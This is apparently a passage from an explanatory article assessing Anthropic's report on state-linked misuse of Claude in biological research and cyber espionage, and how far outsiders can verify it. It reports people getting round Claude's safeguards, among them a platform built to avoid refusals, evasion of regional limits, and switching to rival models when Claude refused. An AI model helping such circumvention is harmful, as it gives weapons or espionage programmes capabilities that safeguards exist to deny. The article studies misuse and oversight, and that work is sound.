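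The biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz, quoted by Wain-Hobson, says it is "not possible to determine" from the report whether the research had any connection to a state weapons programme. To judge that, Koblentz would want to examine the researchers' publications, their institutions and funding, and other evidence that the country has such a programme. Outsiders can't make those checks because Anthropic withheld the names and countries.

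Wain-Hobson, who writes about risky virology for the campaign group Biosafety Now, replies that conscientious researchers don't hide their identities and evade safeguards. This is a fair point about the researcher who asked for vague progress reports and the platform built to avoid refusals. It is weaker as a general argument, because someone in a country without access to Claude has to evade the regional limits even to use it for harmless work.

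Anthropic says it withheld the scientists' names because it doesn't claim they meant harm and naming them could put them in danger. It also says it shares intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. Two outside experts, Andrew Weber and Susan Monarez, reviewed the report before publication, though their review didn't necessarily include checking the conversations behind it. Weber went further than Anthropic, telling Volz that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, a description Anthropic avoids.

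Outsiders can check some of the cyber cases more easily. For several of them, Anthropic published web domains and other technical traces that security researchers can compare with their own records. Microsoft had separately described one of the Russian espionage group's methods, and Anthropic's attribution agrees with earlier public reporting. Anthropic's 2025 report on the Chinese espionage campaign includes no such traces and names no victims, so readers must take much more of it on trust.

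Each company sees only its own part of a case. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves several AI models. The scientists on the chikungunya platform could get an answer from a competitor's model whenever Claude refused, so Anthropic's records don't show how much help they received in total. Anthropic says it shared its findings with the other AI companies affected, but the public account doesn't include what those companies found.
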